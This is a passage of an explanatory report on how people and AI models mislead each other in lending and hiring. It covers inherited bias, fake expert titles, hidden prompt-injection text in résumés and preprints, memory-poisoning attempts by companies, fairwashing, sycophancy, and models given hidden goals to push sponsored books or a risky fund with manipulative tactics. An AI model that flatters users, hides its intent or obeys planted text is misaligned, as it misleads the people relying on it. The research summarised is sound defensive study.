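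Most participants would have earned more by following either model completely, so following the generic model wasn't necessarily careless. The payments therefore rewarded discrimination to some degree, and a loan officer whose bonus depends on defaults could face a similar conflict.

In Wilson and colleagues' study, the recommendations also influenced participants who called them unimportant. Severe bias in line with common stereotypes, such as favouring White candidates for well-paid jobs, changed these participants' choices by about 4 percentage points on average. Equally severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49 points. People may recognise and discount a familiar prejudice more easily than an unfamiliar one.

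### Bias that outlasts the model

In the mixing formula, the reviewer's own gap is fixed, but working with a biased model can change it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether tissue images had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most images but was always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

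In an experiment with 199 people, those with the AI misclassified 35% of these images, compared with 6% for people working alone. The researchers then switched the AI off, and the first group still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for the second. In another experiment, with 197 people, the error rate fell only from 37% with the AI to 33% without it. The bias also spread to images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the rule gave no answer. People who had used the AI classified an average of 3.7 out of 5 of these in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for those who hadn't used it yet.

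Practicing first without the AI did not protect people from its errors. Those who began alone misclassified 7% of the 40/60 images, then 37% once the advice appeared. Most participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes, 58% in the first of these experiments and 81% in the second.

The unaided phase came straight after the assisted one, so these results don't show whether the bias lasts for weeks. Vicente and Matute also suggest that people may have needed time to return to careful checking, rather than having learned a new rule. Misjudging coloured cells also differs from misjudging women or minorities. However, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people became more biased in several domains after repeatedly using biased AI, including a widely used image generator.

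A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), found that warnings reduced the effect, but people with the AI still made more errors than people without it. In one experiment, participants who received no warning had a fairly good idea of how often the AI was wrong, estimating 22% when the true figure was 17%. But they didn't always recognize when it was wrong, and misclassified 29% of the images on which it made an error.

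The bank would find it hard to see the change while the model is in use. If the officer's own gap grew from 2 points to 8, the final gap in the earlier example would rise only from 18.2 to 18.8. But if the bank then withdrew the model, her decisions would have a gap of 8 points. An auditor who used those decisions as an unbiased baseline would underestimate the model's bias.

### Standing and time to overrule

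A reviewer who recognises a biased recommendation still has to be willing to reject it. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer instructions on when to override a model. Interviews with 13 volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are, but they suggest that an officer may treat a model her employer bought as part of company policy.

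The effect of time is harder to assess. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified résumé, in line with real screening, but they didn't test whether more time would have helped. According to an editorial published with the chest X-ray study and quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, clinicians' usual time pressure is likely to make such errors worse. Records from a recruitment company offer some evidence that closer attention is associated with fairer choices.

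### Recruiters who were fairer than the model

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a model listed 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could examine the list and then run their own searches, or skip the list and only search. They contacted an average of about 23 candidates per vacancy.

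The researchers calculated the impact ratio for women relative to men. For the model alone, they selected as many of its top candidates as the recruiter had contacted.

| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Model's top candidates, all vacancies | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who examined the list | 0.854 |
| – chosen from the list | 0.791 |
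| – found in later searches | 0.876 |

Recruiters' choices from the list were closer to parity than the list itself, so human review filtered out some of the imbalance here. When recruiters worked without the model's list, the ratio also improved as they looked more closely, from 0.687 for candidates they saw in search results to 0.693 for those they clicked on and 0.813 for those they contacted. This fits the idea that scrutiny reduces bias, but contacting someone differs from glancing at their entry in more than the time it takes.

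Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of people and AI is "more than the sum of its parts", because the combined ratio of 0.854 is better than either 0.699 or 0.813. This conclusion calls for caution because, under the mixing formula, the combined ratio would fall between 0.699 and 0.813 if recruiters had simply adopted some of the model's choices and otherwise chosen as usual. A ratio outside that range means that the list changed how recruiters searched, or that the vacancies were different.

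The vacancies where recruiters examined the list probably differed from those where they didn't, because recruiters decided when to examine it. The model's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters examined the list, compared with 0.699 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 for the rest. That difference of about 0.03 existed before recruiters chose any candidates, and it accounts for most of the combined process's 0.041 advantage. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that recruiters were fairer than this model than it does that the combined process was fairer than recruiters alone.

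The main ratios compare the selected candidates with everyone in the database, so part of the gap could arise because men and women seek different jobs. Comparisons within occupations make this less likely to explain the whole gap, because women were over-represented in only 13 of 87 job categories.

Jobindex had hidden names, photos and gender from its recruiters, but the model may have learned from choices recruiters made when they could still see names and photos. A loan officer who can see the applicant's name may not do as well as those recruiters.

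### Models that were fairer than their reviewers

When the reviewer is more biased than the model, following it more often makes the final decision fairer. With the earlier numbers swapped, a model gap of 2 points and an officer's gap of 20 give a final gap of 3.8 points if a is 0.9 and 11 if it is 0.5. Gaudeul and colleagues found some benefit of this kind. Their fair model removed the professionals' preference for women but didn't reduce their nationality bias, and the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as strongly with a model as without one. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the European Commission, warns that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination.

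*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews evidence from real court decisions, including a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues of an algorithm that decided which defendants to release before trial. The algorithm could have cut failures to appear and other offences by up to 24.7%, or detention by up to 41.9%, while reducing racial disparities. But the simulation sets a to 1 by assuming that judges always follow the algorithm, which real judges don't do.

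In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences. Judges may follow the advice at different rates for different racial groups, so that their overrides add a racial gap to the one in the advice. This pattern doesn't prove bias, because judges may know relevant facts that weren't available to the algorithm.

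The first randomised trial of such a tool in court covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's risk assessments followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongly predicting who would reoffend didn't differ significantly from those of judges without it. This held across gender and race. The 70% is an acceptance rate, so a could be well below 0.7. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign of over-reliance in the courts, and in Virginia the algorithm's influence declined over time. This may be partly because judges have far more authority to overrule a tool than most employees do.

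Overruling an algorithm more often doesn't reliably mean better or fairer decisions. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances, which the researchers had to collect separately from case reports. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although the address did little to predict whether they would commit an offence or miss their hearing.

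## Manipulating whom the model trusts

A loan officer who doubts a reference can phone the employer who signed it. A language model that receives only the applicant's file has nothing to check the reference against, so it can't tell a false claim that the applicant ran a profitable café for six years from a true one. An assistant with web access can search for more evidence, but most of what it finds is also text that somebody else wrote. Anyone who can put text in front of the model can therefore appear competent, honest or expert without being so.

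### Cheap and costly signals

Economists call an observable action that conveys a hidden quality a signal. In a theory that Michael Spence published in 1973, a signal is informative when it costs capable people less than it costs others:

cost to a capable person < gain from sending the signal < cost to a less capable person

Suppose a carefully tailored proposal raises a programmer's chance of winning a contract by enough to be worth $50. A programmer who understands the job can write the proposal in half an hour, at a cost of $20, while one who doesn't needs half a day, at a cost of $100. Only the first will bother, so a tailored proposal is evidence that its writer understands the job, even if the employer checks none of its claims. If software can write the proposal in seconds, both costs fall to almost nothing, everyone sends one, and the employer learns very little from it.

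*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found this pattern in coding jobs on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short contracts. Before language models became common, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker they hired would complete the job. In the paper's simulation of a market where proposals reveal nothing about ability, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

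The simulation removes the signal completely, so it may overstate the damage. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same platform after it gave some workers a one-click letter writer in April 2023. The correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52%, while the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake, rose by 22%. The study found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages over the next five months. But these overall figures wouldn't show whether good newcomers were losing work to established competitors, a likely effect of relying on reputation.

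The employers in both studies were people, and those with recent hiring experience discounted the letters most. A deployed model doesn't make this adjustment by itself. If it gives weight to a well-written business plan, it will generally keep doing so until someone retrains it or changes its instructions.

### Borrowed expertise

An expert title in a document is very easy to fake. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) measured how much such a title changes a model's answers. They gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets. Each prompt reported that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. The researchers invented these respondents and made their answer right half the time, whatever the label.

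| Questions | Models' errors without advice | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 4–11% | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 13–38% | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The models would have made some of these errors without any advice. Beyond those errors, advice from nine other models added only about 5 percentage points of error in reading comprehension, while advice from nine experts added about 25. Friends had about as much influence as other models. For the moral questions, "wrong" means only that an answer differed from the dataset's label.

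In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The models being tested seldom changed their original answer. When the person was an expert, they did so in 7% to 13% of cases, and 81% to 95% of those changes were toward the expert's answer. When the person was a friend, only 28% to 40% of changes were toward the friend's answer, so the models moved more often toward the other model's.

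In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, followed by one line stating which answer a certain person thought was right. That person held one of four ranks, which in medicine ran from first-year student to board-certified physician. Endorsements of wrong answers generally lowered accuracy more as the person's rank rose.

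A small version of the DeepSeek-R1 model answered 54.3% of one set of medical exam questions correctly without a hint. Wrong hints from a first-year student reduced its accuracy to 52.4%, and wrong hints from a physician reduced it to 18.7%. Correct hints from a physician raised accuracy to 92.4%, but correct hints from a first-year student lowered it to 41.6%, so a low rank may count against an answer. When the physician was wrong, the model also became more confident in its answers.

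In mathematics, however, two models did better with a wrong hint than with none, although the benefit shrank as the rank rose. One of them, Phi-4, scored only 18.1% without hints, about the same as guessing, so the bare question format probably suited it badly.

Four of the 11 models were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem in steps before answering, and they were about as susceptible as the others. Training a model to reason therefore doesn't remove its deference to titles. However, Mammen and colleagues read each answer directly from the probabilities the model assigned to the options, without letting it write out any reasoning, so a model that reasons at length might still catch the error. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so leading commercial models may also behave differently.

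Mammen and colleagues could partly undo the effect by changing the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside a language model. They recorded activations for correct answers written in the style of a professor and in the style of a high-school student. The average difference between the two gave them a direction in the model's internal space that roughly corresponds to expertise. When they subtracted this direction while a model processed a question with a misleading hint from a physician, accuracy moved back toward its level without hints. Adding it made low-ranking people more persuasive to the model.

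None of the texts used to find this direction mentioned a title, which suggests that scholarly-sounding prose and an expert's title affect a model in partly the same way. A bank could use the method only on a model whose internals it can access. Weakening the direction would presumably also reduce the model's gain from experts who are right, which was 38 points for DeepSeek-R1.

### Why deference is usually right

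Nine real experts who independently agree are very likely to be correct, even when a fairly good model disagrees. If the labels in Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts had been true, a model that followed the experts in only 37% of disagreements would have deferred too little. Nothing in the prompts showed that the experts were invented and their answers uninformative.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that. Suppose that a share f of all claims of unanimous expert support is invented, that invented claims are right half the time, and that genuine ones are always right. Then:

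probability that the claim is right = (1 − f) + f/2 = 1 − f/2

If a model is right 90% of the time on its own and its errors are unrelated to errors in the claims, it should follow a claim that contradicts its answer only when that claim is more than 90% likely to be right. That requires f, the share of claims that are invented, to be below 20%. If invented claims are always wrong, as they might be when only weak applicants need them, the limit falls to 10%. Requiring more experts doesn't help, because a forger can invent nine as easily as one.

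Training models to distrust experts in general would make much of the models' advice worse. The problem is unverified credibility. A valuation the bank commissioned from a surveyor deserves more trust than the same words in a document the applicant uploaded, but the model can account for this only if the bank records each document's source and gives the model that information.

### Which source prevails when facts conflict

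A file may also contain conflicting facts. For example, a business register might give the bakery's opening year as 2019, while a social media post gives 2023. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied such conflicts with 13 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. They wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and organisations, and the tables in each pair differed in one fact. They measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to sources.

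The models generally preferred government sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked governments and newspapers above both private individuals and social media users. The models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Most ranked the sources the same way when they were allowed to say that the question had no answer, an option most of them used in only a minority of cases.

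Repetition overturned this ranking. When the researchers showed the same social media user's table twice and the government's once, all 13 models preferred the social media version. The repetition changed the probabilities by an average of 30 percentage points. Showing identical tables from two different users changed them by 34 points. When one table named both users, the change was only 6 points, although just as many people supported the claim. The models therefore responded mostly to repeated text and much less to the number of sources. If several websites copied a competitor's false complaint about the bakery, the complaint could outweigh an official record.

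Schuster and colleagues told models to judge the credibility of each source and ignore simple repetition, but this usually didn't restore the original ranking. Training one small model further and prompting it about credibility worked better, reducing the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources. The experiment used neat tables and fictional facts, so the method may work less well on real web pages, where copies differ in wording.

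Asking a model which sources it finds credible would be a poor test of these preferences. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models' stated preference was the opposite of the one they showed when resolving conflicts.

The right ranking is also unclear. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but point out that special interests can capture institutions and that marginalised individuals are sometimes more credible than the official view. An applicant disputing an entry in a government register would be at a disadvantage with most of these models, even if she were right.

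### Planted text in real documents

Some job applicants already hide text in their résumés for screening software to read. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés collected by hireEZ, a recruitment software company. The study's detector flagged 2,030, or about 1%, as containing text that human readers couldn't see. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text contained only professional content, such as extra skills or work experience. The rest included instructions to the model. The emphasis on professional content fits the heavy weight models give to competence. Such text is hard to recognise from its wording, because a false list of skills reads like a true one. In a test, two general-purpose detectors that look for suspicious instructions found only 5% and 7% of the doctored résumés.

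The practice is older than screening by language models. In the collection covering the longest period, the share of flagged résumés was between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, when applicants were probably targeting keyword-matching software. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound because the detector may miss some cases. But about 14% of its flags were false alarms in their own check, so the true share could also be slightly lower. They counted attempts and did not measure whether these helped any applicant get an interview.

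Research on peer review, in which scientists assess each other's papers before publication, gives a better idea of how well such text works. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a July 2025 audit that found 18 preprints (papers made public before review) with hidden requests for a favorable AI review. Experiments have shown that hidden instructions can raise a paper's ratings. Authors can also raise ratings without hiding anything, as in one study described in the same paper, where rewriting manuscripts without changing their science raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points.

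In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded only the abstract of each paper and didn't need to know which model would review it. When the first AI review had recommended rejection, the rewording succeeded more than half the time. It also raised the scores for soundness, which is a clear fault because rewording an abstract can't make an experiment sounder.

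Over 60 days, security researchers at Microsoft (2026) found 50 attempts by 31 companies to make AI assistants remember the companies as trusted sources or recommend them in later conversations. These were legitimate businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. A successful attempt could affect the answers a person gets to investment or medical questions weeks later, when they would have no reason to connect those answers with a website they had once visited.

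The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases earlier behaviour could no longer be reproduced. Microsoft sells both an AI assistant and security software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its examples of serious harm, such as a small business losing its reserves on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. In hiring and consumer advice, there is good evidence that people try to manipulate models, but much less evidence of how often these attempts change a real decision.

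### Honest applicants and a known rule

Honest applicants also write for the model. *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* (Cawley, 2026) reports that people are rewriting their CVs to get past the first stage of selection. They have some reason to, since Xu and colleagues found that language models favour text they generated themselves.

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found that presentation can change how models rank candidates even when the qualifications stay the same. The study invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and presented each candidate's qualifications in five ways, including a version with more polished prose and one with the kind of layout damage that file conversion causes. Six small open models scored every résumé separately. When both candidates in a pair changed from the original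 presentation to the same new one, the models' ranking of the two changed in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B identified the stronger candidate most often, in 78.1% of pairs, but its ranking still changed in 29.6% of comparisons.

These rates include pairs of equally qualified candidates and count changes from a tie to a preference, so many of the changes may be harmless. Both candidates' presentation changed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much one candidate would gain if only she polished her résumé. It does show that an applicant can't assume these models will evaluate only the content of a document. An applicant who replaces a layout that the software misreads isn't manipulating the model, because she is raising its trust in her toward the level she deserves.

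A bank still has to expect that some applicants will exaggerate, and its response can harm those who don't. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models this as a game between a jury and a contestant. The jury designs a decision rule, and the contestant, who knows the rule, can spend money or effort to change some of their details. The jury wants to judge the contestant's original details, so it has to choose a rule that accounts for the changes.

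*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a numerical example in which people with a score of 50 or 51 are fully qualified, but the jury raises the cutoff to 52 because people may game the rule. Those with 50 or 51 must now spend resources to reach 52, although the jury could have recognised them as qualified if nobody gamed the rule. Similarly, a bank might discount every business plan because it assumes some exaggeration. A baker who describes her prospects accurately would then receive less than she deserves, unless she exaggerated as well.

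Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) shows that hiding a fixed rule stops being an advantage once people pool what they know about it. This could happen quickly if a lender uses a publicly available model, because applicants can test draft applications on the same model. The paper also shows that choosing at random between several rules can work better, since applicants don't know which one to prepare for. The best random rule never does worse than the best fixed one. But in lending, two applicants with identical files could then receive different decisions, and the lender would have to explain to the one it refused that the difference was due to chance.

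## Manipulating the reviewer's trust in the model

An adversarial explanation is framed to make a reviewer accept a wrong recommendation. Someone who controls a loan assistant's explanations can influence the loan officer without changing the recommendation itself, as an applicant gaming the assistant would. Suppose the model wrongly recommends refusing the bakery loan. The officer might reopen the file if told only that the risk of default is high, but might not if given a calm paragraph citing failure rates for food businesses.

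*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) describes an attacker who can change the model's explanation but not the file, the model's answer or the options on the screen. The attacker might slip instructions into the model's prompt, train the model on doctored examples, or intercept and rewrite its text before it reaches the screen. An outside intruder could do any of these, but a supplier or deployer doesn't need to break in. The supplier of a loan assistant often writes the template for its explanations and may earn more if officers accept more loans, while the bank that deploys it may want unfair refusals to look fair.

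### Wrong answers with good explanations

Fan and colleagues recruited 205 adults from a US university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation written by the language model Llama-3.3-70B. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong, in random order. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what it was based on.

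The researchers varied the explanations in four ways. The reasoning could be, for example, a series of steps, an analogy or a "what if" comparison. The evidence could be citations and statistics, an equation or proof, or nothing external. The tone could be flattering, empathetic or neutral, and the format could be plain or use visual emphasis such as bullet points. Counting the plain versions, there were 126 combinations.

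Their main measure is the trust miscalibration gap:

gap = mean trust with the adversarial explanation − mean trust with the benign explanation

In the experiment, the benign explanation was a valid explanation of a right answer. A gap of zero means that people trust wrong answers as much as right ones, so it is not a sign of good calibration. People who could always tell the difference would produce a gap close to −6.

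| Basis of trust | Share of ratings of wrong answers | Mean trust, wrong answers | Mean trust, right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Own knowledge | 19.9% | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Trust in AI | 14.4% | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 |
| All ratings | 100% | 4.43 | 4.80 | −0.37 |

The paper's main claim, that people trusted right and wrong answers almost equally, holds for those who relied on the explanation. Across all ratings, participants trusted wrong answers only 0.37 points less than right ones. Even people who relied on their own knowledge rated their trust in wrong answers above the midpoint of 4, so some of them probably thought they knew the answer when they didn't.

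### Where people were most vulnerable

| Questions | Mean trust, wrong answers | Mean trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
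| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

On hard questions, and in medicine and business, participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones. This may be because exam writers choose plausible wrong options, and on a hard question one of these may look better than the right answer, whatever explanation comes with it. Persuasive framing is a less likely reason, because the right answers came with the same kinds of explanation. In either case, participants were worst at telling right answers from wrong ones in two of the fields where organisations most want to use AI advice.

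Citations and statistics raised trust most consistently, and a neutral tone generally worked better than flattery or empathy. The most persuasive combination had a gap of +0.91. That figure is probably inflated, because the 126 combinations averaged only about 45 ratings of wrong answers each. With ratings this variable, the best of 126 equally persuasive combinations would score roughly 0.7 points above the average by chance.

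Young people and those with less formal education distinguished least between right and wrong answers. The gap was −0.14 for people aged 18 to 24 and −0.48 or lower for every older group. It was −0.19 for people with some college or an associate degree, compared with −0.59 for those with a master's degree. The two groups may overlap, since 84 of the 205 participants were under 25 and some were probably still students.

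Fan and colleagues also call people with strong initial trust in AI especially vulnerable, because these people rated wrong answers fairly high, at 4.61. But they rated right answers 5.78. That gap of −1.17 was larger than the gap for any age or education group, so by the study's own measure they were unusually good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### What the ratings leave open

Fan and colleagues' participants reported their trust but never made a decision. The question on the sample screen was how much they trusted the explanation, not whether they would act on the answer. Jones and colleagues' students often followed an adviser they had rated as unreliable, so Fan and colleagues' trust ratings can't be converted into a rate of wrong decisions.

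Another problem is that participants named the basis of their trust only after seeing each answer. Suppose 100 people see a wrong answer, and 20 of them recognise the error, rate it 1 and cite their own knowledge. The other 80 rate it 4.6 and cite the explanation. If everyone who sees a right answer also rates it 4.6 and cites the explanation, the ratings of the two explanation groups match, even though a fifth of the people caught the error. In the study, about 65% cited the explanation for right answers and about 65% for wrong ones, so a large net shift away from citing the explanation seems unlikely. But the people who cited it for right answers could still have differed from those who cited it for wrong ones.

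The difference of 0.06 points was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that trust was equal, but the 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.18 rules out a large difference within this group. Selection is therefore a more serious problem than sample size.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because the adversarial explanations supported wrong answers and the benign ones supported right answers. To isolate the effect of framing, researchers would have to show the same wrong answer with a plain explanation and with a persuasive one. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) comes closer to this, although it concerns news headlines. In the study, 1,192 people rated how far they believed true and false headlines before and after an AI classified them. Some participants saw only a wrong classification, while others also saw an explanation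 for it by GPT-3, an early language model. This design can separate the effect of the explanation from that of the wrong classification. The study found that deceptive systems with explanations were more convincing than honest ones.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that most of their participants were not trained professionals, who have different incentives and more knowledge to check claims against. The participants also saw three wrong answers for every right one, which may have made them more suspicious than an officer whose assistant is usually right.

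### Fair explanations of unfair models

Misleading explanations were a concern before language models could write them. Many earlier systems were black boxes, models whose internal logic users couldn't see. One way to explain such a model is to find a short list of rules that reproduces most of its decisions. The share of decisions the rules reproduce is called the explanation's fidelity. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) pointed out that an explanation with high fidelity can still hide a model's biases, and showed in a user study that such explanations could mislead even experts in the field into trusting a problematic model.

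A deployer can exploit this. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines the term as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical values. Its program, LaundryML, searches for lists of rules that closely match an unfair model's decisions but look much fairer.

Suppose a bank's model approves 350 of 500 men and 300 of 500 women with equivalent finances, a gap of 10 percentage points. A list of rules that approves 325 of each has no gender gap. It needs to differ from the model on only 25 men and 25 women, so it can reproduce 95% of the model's decisions. An officer who sees only the rules would conclude that the model treats men and women equally.

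*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that explanatory rules designed to rationalise one group of a model's decisions could also rationalise its later unfair decisions, and that the attack could transfer to other models. A bank could therefore prepare a fair-looking explanation for one set of complaints and reuse it for the next. According to the paper, detection is likely to be difficult in practice. It proposes measuring the risk by finding the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity explanations. If the range is wide, the deployer has plenty of room to pick a flattering explanation.

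Fairwashing changes the explanation but not the decisions. A paired audit of the model's decisions could still find the 10-point gap, provided the auditor has access to the model and not just the rules.

### Agreement and flattery

A model can also gain unearned trust without an attacker. Developers train chat models partly on people's approval of the models' answers, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

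A reviewer can mistake an assistant's agreement for a second opinion. Suppose the loan officer's first impression is right 70% of the time. If a colleague agrees with 80% of her right impressions and 20% of her wrong ones, his agreement raises the chance that she is right to 90%. If an assistant agrees with 90% of her right impressions and 80% of her wrong ones, its agreement raises the chance only to 72%. An officer who treats the two as equally informative will be far too confident when the assistant agrees with her.

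Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In an experiment from their 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic version reported 8% more trust in its capability and reliability, and 9% more in its morality, than those who talked to a non-sycophantic version. Participants described the two versions as "objective" and "fair" about equally often.

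The researchers told the non-sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The experiment therefore compared agreement with condemnation, and it doesn't show that flattery earns more trust than balanced advice.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They first tested how well each version kept to the truth when a simulated user repeatedly pushed for another answer. The version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 81.9%, the ordinary version, which had no special instructions, scored 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version scored 8.7%. Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and 198 others used one for feedback on emails. People trusted the accurate version less than the ordinary one, but adding flattery did not significantly increase trust, respect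 or satisfaction. The versions also did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions.

Each study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed small effects. Still, the results suggest that ordinary models already agree with users enough to get most of the available approval. A developer that makes its model more willing to disagree may get lower user ratings, even if the model's answers improve.

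More flattery can reduce trust. In an experiment with 224 people, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) found that agreement raised trust when the model's tone was neutral but lowered it when the model also paid compliments, because the agreement then seemed less authentic. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that a neutral tone was more persuasive. People may still choose a flattering assistant for other reasons. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that most participants preferred sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

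These experiments mostly concern personal matters, opinions and writing. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) covers financial advice. Contrary to the study's hypothesis, models did not soften their fraud warnings for investors who were already enthusiastic. Seven models advised on 12 investments in 3,360 conversations. No model endorsed a fraudulent investment at first, whereas lay people in the same role endorsed 13% to 14%. After investors pushed back, the models reversed their position in only 9 of 3,350 observations.

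After one round of pressure, GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by an average of 2.33 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while those of the Claude and Gemini models grew slightly stronger. The models' caution also led them to endorse only 44.1% of the legitimate low-risk investments, compared with 78.3% for the lay people. The frauds had fairly clear warning signs, such as impossible returns, so the results may not extend to a business plan that is merely too optimistic.

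### Sponsored advice and hidden goals

A supplier can also instruct a model to favor certain products without telling the user. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chat assistant based on one of five leading models. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

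| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with model told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The accuracy figure is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, with participants who noticed no bias scored as zero. Most failures came from participants not noticing any bias. When the model tried to persuade people without hiding its intent, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted. Telling the model to hide that intent made the promotion harder to detect but also less effective.

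The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Given the uncertainty, the true reduction could be as much as 12 points. Even then, people would have chosen sponsored books much more often than they did with the search page.

The harm in this experiment was small, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse than the others. After learning which books were sponsored, most people who had preferred their book to a $1 bonus still did. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) made the conflict of interest clearer by giving twelve models a choice between a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and a comparable one at $500 to $700. A short user request for a table was enough to stop the sponsored recommendations.

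*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial task, participants divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. The model had a hidden goal of promoting one fund, and in some conversations it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments instead.

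Among people who had initially preferred the other fund, 65% switched after talking to the model with manipulative tactics. The figure was 62% when the model had only the hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive, and 35% in the card group. The effect on real behaviour was smaller. About 60% of people in the two chat groups agreed to stake bonus money on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% in the card group.

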